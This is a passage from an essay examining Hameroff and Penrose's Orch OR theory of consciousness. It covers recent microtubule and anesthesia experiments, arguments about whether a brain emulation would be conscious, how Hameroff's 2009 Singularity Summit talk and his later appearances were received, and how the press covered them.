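The theory's supporters can now point to laboratory results. In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2022), Kalra, Benny and colleagues measured how far energy travels through the tubulin lattice. They used ultraviolet light to excite tryptophan, one of the protein's building blocks, and attached a dye that drains the energy away. They calculated the distance from how much sooner the tryptophan stopped glowing as they added more dye. The energy traveled 6.6 nanometers in microtubules and 4 in loose tubulin, while the standard theory of energy hopping between molecules predicted about 2.3. The anesthetics etomidate and isoflurane shortened the distance in microtubules to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometers.

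Energy moves farther than expected, and anesthetics hinder it slightly. But the distance, 6.6 nanometers, is less than the length of one tubulin unit, and the researchers suggested that the standard calculation might fail for molecules packed so closely. They also thought living things were unlikely to use the effect. Hameroff and Penrose were co-authors.

*Conscious active inference II* (Wiest and Puniani, 2025) puts more weight on superradiance, in which many molecules emit light together and more strongly than they would separately. Experimenters have found it in microtubules at room temperature, and it grows stronger in larger structures. This is a real quantum effect in the protein that Orch OR is about, but Orch OR requires superpositions of mass that last until gravity collapses them, and a flash of light after ultraviolet excitation is not evidence of those. *Dimensional convergence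 at the nanoscale* makes the useful proposal to test whether anesthetics weaken superradiance in proportion to their dose.

Orch OR also predicts that a drug that stabilizes microtubules should make an animal harder to anesthetize. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on eight rats in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They gave the rats isoflurane in repeated sessions before and after an injection of epothilone B, and timed how long each rat took to stop righting itself when turned on its back. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug. After receiving epothilone B, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average, with seven of the eight showing an increase.

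Every session with epothilone B came after the sessions without it, so the rats may have slowed because they had become used to isoflurane. Four other rats that never received epothilone B also slowed by 69 seconds over about 70 days. The researchers' most cautious estimate was that tolerance could account for 40 of the 69 seconds in the main group, though their data were also consistent with no tolerance. When they left out eight extreme measurements, the confidence interval for the delay shrank to between 13 and 43 seconds, and 40 seconds of tolerance could explain nearly all of that delay.

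A larger experiment with randomly assigned control groups gave a different result. In *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice* (2025), Li and colleagues gave groups of 11 or 12 mice either a drug or salt water for two to five weeks, then raised the isoflurane step by step.

| Drug | Effect on microtubules | Isoflurane at which half the mice lost the reflex | Same, with salt water |
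|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilizes | 0.75% | 0.97% |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilizes | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| Vinblastine | Destabilizes | 0.74% | 0.98% |

Epothilone D, a close relative of the drug in the rat study, made the mice easier to anesthetize, and so did a drug with the opposite effect on microtubules. Only paclitaxel, which barely enters the brain, worked in the predicted direction, and its effect was small. Yet Wiest and Puniani say the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" the link between microtubule drugs and anesthesia, and Ma and Wang say it broadly replicated the rat result. The mouse results support the general idea that these drugs change how isoflurane works, but they contradict the more specific prediction about stabilizers, unless differences in species, dose or length of treatment explain the reversal.

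If better experiments confirm that isoflurane acts partly through microtubules, the effect could still have a classical explanation. Khan and colleagues acknowledge one, in which the anesthetic disrupts the transport of supplies inside neurons and so weakens their synapses. They think Orch OR fits better because it predicted a role for microtubules in advance. But an emulation could include weaker synapses without simulating any quantum physics.

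### What a copy would keep

Chalmers had given a reason in the 1990s to expect that an emulation would be conscious. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. They then replace the others one by one until your whole brain is silicon. Your behavior stays the same throughout because the chips preserve the functional organization that produces it. If you have no conscious experience at the end, it must have either vanished when a single neuron was replaced or faded along the way. If it faded, then at some point you saw a faint pink and sincerely insisted that it was bright red, while reasoning perfectly well about everything else. Chalmers finds both possibilities very implausible and concludes that a copy with the same functional organization would also be conscious.

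Chalmers's argument depends on a chip that can do everything a neuron does. Hameroff could say that no such chip is possible, because a neuron's output depends partly on its microtubules. But if microtubules follow rules that a computer can calculate, even quantum rules, the chip could in principle calculate their effect on the neuron. It might be hopelessly slow, since the number of values needed to describe a quantum system can double with each added part, but the argument requires only that the chip be possible.

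Hameroff could also accept that the chip matches the neuron's behavior but deny that it supports experience, because calculating a collapse does not produce one. This raises the earlier problem of the person who insists on bright red. It also implies that experience has no effect on what people do, an idea he rejected when he spoke to Dench in 2009.

His other statements from that year are mixed on whether intelligence depends on consciousness. In the Lifeboat comments, he attributed consciousness to quantum effects "not necessary for intelligence/cognition". But he also thought consciousness probably enhances intelligence, and he told Dench that a zombie indistinguishable from a person might be impossible in practice. The two views are compatible if consciousness helps a mind without being essential to it. In that case, an emulation that left out the quantum effects should think or act somewhat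 differently from the original, and people who knew the original might notice.

The advantage Hameroff had in mind was non-computability, an idea he took from Penrose, who holds that no step-by-step procedure could produce the outcome of a collapse. Hameroff gave the example of a predator chasing its prey, in which the animal with non-computable processes "is not going to be predictable" and so always wins. However, random noise would also make an animal unpredictable, and neurons have plenty of it.

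Penrose's own argument starts from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose argues that mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so their understanding can't consist of following rules. Critics usually reply that mathematicians can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody knows this about the rules a human brain might follow. AI systems on ordinary chips now prove hard theorems, which makes non-computable physics look less necessary for mathematical insight.

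If Penrose is right anyway, the chip in Chalmers's argument cannot exist, and no emulation on an ordinary computer could fully reproduce a person. A standard quantum computer wouldn't solve this, because an ordinary computer could compute anything it can, given enough time. If he is wrong about non-computability but the brain still uses quantum states, emulation is more promising. One reader told Hameroff in a comment on the Lifeboat post that engineers could build a quantum computer for microtubules. Quantum theory forbids exactly copying an unknown quantum state, so the machine could not duplicate a passing thought, but it could run the same kind of process on whatever lasting information a scan had recovered.

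Orch OR's formula would also require such a machine to hold enough mass in superposition for the superposition to collapse by itself at the right moments, but engineers design quantum computers to avoid losing their superpositions. Hameroff's orbiting arrays might qualify, since they would be made of tubulin.

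## How attendees and the press received the talk

Hameroff did not expect the summit to welcome his figures, which raised the target for matching a brain. "So they don't like that," he told Dench before the talk, and then, "we'll see how that goes." The talk went badly, but the two attendees whose accounts survive complained less about his figures than about a rushed talk with little new in it.

### Two people in the audience

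Ari Schulman, who wrote his post for The New Atlantis while Hameroff was speaking, described him "plowing right into" consciousness and then using neuroscience terms faster than anyone could follow. After a few more of these terms, Hameroff said, "Uh, I don't have time to explain that." The audience laughed, and Schulman guessed that this was the first thing they had understood.

Hameroff also showed a clip from *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy built to love. Schulman, whose post describes the presentation as a "completely scattered talk," calls the movie terrible but doesn't say what the clip was meant to illustrate. Time ran out before the questions, though the organizers allowed one while Nielsen was setting up. Schulman says the question wasn't about the content of the talk, and the host cut Hameroff off before he could answer.

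Other talks also failed to impress Schulman. In a post from the lunch break he called Sandberg's talk "mostly like a hodgepodge", while admitting that he had been distracted, and said he had quickly lost interest in a talk on building with DNA. But he had reasons to be interested in Hameroff's subject. He had recently published an essay titled "Why Minds Are Not Like Computers", and as Nielsen's talk began he was wondering whether quantum computing offers a way around "having to express intelligence as a computable function". Penrose's non-computable physics is meant to offer one, and Hameroff had been promoting it for some fifteen years. If Hameroff mentioned it on stage, Schulman missed it. That someone this interested in the subject stopped paying attention suggests that the delivery was at fault.

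Razib Khan reviewed the talks for Discover after the weekend, most of them in a few sentences, and said he went to the summit mostly to socialize. He had the impression that Hameroff was repeating his 2006 talk to the atheists, and Schulman's posts give this some support. In a summary of the first day, Schulman complained that many speakers seemed to have adapted talks from elsewhere, adding a little about the Singularity at the beginning and end. His live post describes Hameroff "bringing it back to the Singularity" only after the material on gamma waves.

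Khan's other remark, that Hameroff had "cribbed" from *The Emperor's New Mind*, is less fair. The idea about microtubules was Hameroff's own, so his figure for the brain's operations can't have come from Penrose's book. Khan also thought that consciousness and the continuity of the self are illusions and not worth much worry, so a talk about the hard problem was unlikely to win him over.

Other attendees did care about consciousness, which Khan noticed kept coming up in the questions about Sandberg's and Koene's talks. When the computer scientist Itamar Arel suggested that artificial general intelligence might be about ten years away and asked for a show of hands, most of the audience disagreed. Hameroff's audience was therefore interested in his subject and used to hearing doubts.

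### Nielsen and Kurzweil

Hameroff joined in the questions after Nielsen's talk. Khan found him "kind of aggressive" and thought Nielsen had drawn out one answer to avoid a follow-up from him. Khan doesn't report what Hameroff asked, and he was guessing at Nielsen's motive.

Schulman's post on Nielsen's talk mentions that someone asked whether consciousness requires quantum computing. The questioner probably wasn't Hameroff, though it would have been a natural question for him to ask. The post doesn't mention him, and Schulman, who had watched him on stage less than an hour earlier, would probably have named him.

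Hameroff thought that brains already performed quantum computation, whereas Nielsen had treated it as something that intelligent machines might take up later. Nielsen warned that the popular picture of a quantum computer, as a machine in many states at once, is misleading, and he listed only a few known uses, such as factoring large numbers. On the Singularity, he speculated that conventional AIs might build better, quantum ones, perhaps within hours of surpassing people. The quantum AIs might understand quantum mechanics more easily than humans, who evolved in a world where its effects are hard to see.

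Kurzweil asked the first question. He told Nielsen that this was the clearest description of quantum computing he had heard. He then said that AI did not need quantum computing to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in a typed conversation. He promised to think during the day about whether consciousness needed quantum computing.

Kurzweil returned to the subject at the start of his closing remarks that evening. According to Schulman in The New Atlantis (2009), he repeated his point about the Turing test and added that he didn't think quantum phenomena were involved in brain processes. He then asked whether they might be necessary for consciousness. Schulman calls the answer "rambling" and doesn't record it, but he was puzzled that Kurzweil had left the question open: "How could they be involved in consciousness but not in brain processes?"

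If experience depends on the brain, any quantum effects that experience requires must occur there. Kurzweil may have raised the possibility only to dismiss it, or he may have used "brain processes" to mean only those that produce intelligent behavior. Schulman's note is too brief to settle which.

Hameroff could have accepted Kurzweil's first point, since he had written weeks earlier that intelligence does not need quantum effects. They disagreed about the brain, and Schulman records Kurzweil's opinion on this but no argument for it. Schulman also records no reply from Kurzweil to the figure of 10^25 operations per second, which does not depend on quantum physics and threatened Kurzweil's forecasts more directly.

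Kurzweil expected machines to become conscious one day. In *Machine Intelligence*, her report for Forbes, Myers (2009) writes that he answered doubters in the audience by asking how anyone would test for consciousness. Without such a test, though, his prediction is no more certain than Hameroff's denial that machines will become conscious.

### Twenty minutes

Hameroff's slot was the shortest of the first day apart from the welcome. *Conference sessions* lists him for 20 minutes, most other speakers for at least 25, and Nielsen for 40. Kurzweil ran over by 20 minutes that evening, and Schulman says nobody else exceeded their time.

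In 20 minutes, Hameroff covered the hard problem, gamma synchrony, microtubules and the Singularity, and showed a film clip. Khan thought a substantial minority of the audience was non-technical. Schulman partly blamed the format, writing that the day's talks were too short for anything but an overview and that far too many speakers had gone into more detail than people could absorb. Khan noticed that Anna Salamon, who opened the day with a half-hour slot, also had to hurry at the end.

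Still, Ed Boyden had only 25 minutes that afternoon and was much better received. Bryan Bishop, trying to transcribe the talk for Jata's exchange of notes, complained that "Ed talks way too fast", and Khan found the talk dense. But Khan also called the work "pretty mind-blowing", and Zimmer was impressed enough to visit Boyden's laboratory. Boyden had an experiment that was easy to follow, and Hameroff had no comparable result in 2009. Boyden's team had put a gene for a light-sensitive protein into the eyes of blind mice, and the mice then found their way out of a water maze almost as often as healthy ones.

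The short slot therefore explains why Hameroff hurried and why there was no question period, but he chose to cover that much in it. The slot also left his argument almost untested. Of Schulman's complaints, only his objection to counting the brain's operations addressed the argument. Khan's were about originality and manners. None of the surviving accounts describes anyone challenging what Hameroff said about gamma synchrony or asking for evidence that tubulins compute. Although the poor reception is good evidence about the talk, it is therefore very weak evidence about the theory.

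### Reporters in search of a skeptic

Most of the press left Hameroff out altogether.

| Outlet and writer | Main subjects | Hameroff |
|---|---|---|
| The New Atlantis, Schulman | Most of the talks, one post each | A full post |
| Discover, Khan | Nearly all the talks, in brief | Two short sentences, and the questions to Nielsen |
| Forbes, Myers | Kurzweil, Thiel, robotic cars, brain implants | Not mentioned |
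| Scientific American, Zimmer | Chalmers, Kurzweil, Boyden, Sandberg, Koene, Marcus | Not mentioned |
| Popular Science, Stuart Fox | Salamon, Sandberg, Chalmers, Wolfram, Kurzweil | Not mentioned |
| Reason, Ronald Bailey | Salamon, Sandberg, Koene, Chalmers, Kurzweil | Not mentioned |
| Popular Mechanics, Glenn Derene | Uploading, Marcus | Not mentioned |
| Singularity Hub, David Orban | Wolfram and Benford, Yudkowsky | Not mentioned |

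The entries for Forbes, Scientific American and Fox's first post are based on the full articles. Fox's other three posts and the articles by Derene and Orban come from Andy Ross's digest, which abridges them and could have left out a passing mention of the talk. Bailey's article is also in the digest, and a blogger reprinted a longer extract in *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009). The longer extract describes the case for uploading in some detail, including Sandberg's remark that he would not be the first to volunteer, but doesn't mention that another speaker had attacked it.

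Some reporters covering the summit were looking for a skeptic. Myers quoted a Berkeley doctoral student, who had not attended, as saying that human-comparable AI is "really hard". Zimmer called Olaf Sporns, a neuroscientist at Indiana University, who said of uploading, "This is not going to happen." Zimmer had also hoped that the psychologist Gary Marcus would demolish the idea of the Singularity on stage. Marcus instead proposed improving human memory with implants, and Zimmer wrote that he "had lost another skeptic".

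At the summit, Hameroff had already disputed the main assumptions behind uploading, but he was harder for reporters to quote as a skeptic than Sporns was. A reporter who quoted Hameroff would have had to explain microtubules and add that most scientists rejected his theory about them. Sporns's doubts needed little explanation because he studied the brain's wiring and had built a computer model of it.

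Fox reached conclusions close to Hameroff's without relying on tubulin. After hearing Kurzweil, he was not convinced that a digital brain would become conscious. He predicted that neuroscientists would keep finding new complexity in the brain, which would raise the computing power needed to reproduce it and so delay the Singularity. This matches Hameroff's point about a moving goal post, but Fox based it on a comparison between brain research and the Human Genome Project, whose results had shown how much biologists still didn't understand. Zimmer made the same comparison, and he also doubted Kurzweil's dates without relying on tubulin.

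That November, Schulman recommended six of the summit's videos. Hameroff's was not among them, but a few videos were still missing and his may have been one of those.

### Later encounters

None of the accounts from 2009 praises the talk, but people who hoped for the Singularity kept inviting Hameroff to speak. In June 2013 he and Kurzweil appeared in New York at Global Future 2045, a conference that the Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov's organization held to promote radical life extension. *The world according to Itskov* (Dambrot, 2013) reports that this time Hameroff and Penrose, who joined by video, proposed a way to upload a mind using quantum teleportation.

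In quantum teleportation, physicists transfer the quantum state of one particle to a distant one, destroying the state of the original. Hameroff suggested using this method to transfer the quantum states of a brain's microtubules to a different medium. It would move a mind without copying it, so it would rule out the backups that Koene had wanted in 2009.

Dambrot was open to quantum effects in biology and cited evidence from photosynthesis and bird navigation, but his comment on quantum neurobiology was "Not so much." Koene, a leading advocate of emulation who also spoke at the conference, raised the question of whether quantum physics is relevant to understanding brain function in his presentation.

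Kurzweil was much less open. Danaylov (2013), who hosts the Singularity Weblog podcast, writes in *Dr. Stuart Hameroff* that the "usually mild-mannered" Kurzweil "went out of his way" to make clear that Orch OR was totally wrong. Danaylov does not give Kurzweil's reasons or say whether he spoke from the stage. Dambrot's summary of Kurzweil's own talk, about pattern recognition in the cortex, does not mention this criticism. The position Danaylov describes is harder than Kurzweil's in 2009, when he treated the role of quantum effects in consciousness as a question.

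The video's original description on Singularity Weblog adds that other scientists at the conference called the theory "speculative", "non-testable" and "unscientific". Researchers have since tested its prediction about microtubule drugs and anesthesia in rats and mice, with conflicting results, which weakens the claim that it is non-testable.

Danaylov admired the "calm but firm" way in which Hameroff and Penrose defended their position, while Khan had formed a very different impression four years earlier. Danaylov then filmed an interview with Hameroff in his operating room in Arizona and published it in September 2013. Hameroff had an hour, three times his slot at the summit, and answered without seeing the questions in advance. They discussed why most scientists disdain Orch OR and how an experiment might prove or disprove it.

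Hameroff was still being invited to speak years later. According to his list of appearances, he and Penrose gave a talk in August 2018 at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped found, on whether quantum computing is biologically feasible.

Danaylov returned to the interview thirteen years later in a post on the Lifeboat Foundation's site. He thought large language models had turned a niche dispute into "the decisive question of our century", though he didn't say Hameroff was right. If consciousness is computation, he wrote, machines will eventually become conscious, and if it isn't, they never will. Neither conclusion follows, because consciousness might require a kind of computation that nobody ever builds into a machine, and if it depends on some physical process instead, engineers might one day build a machine that has it.
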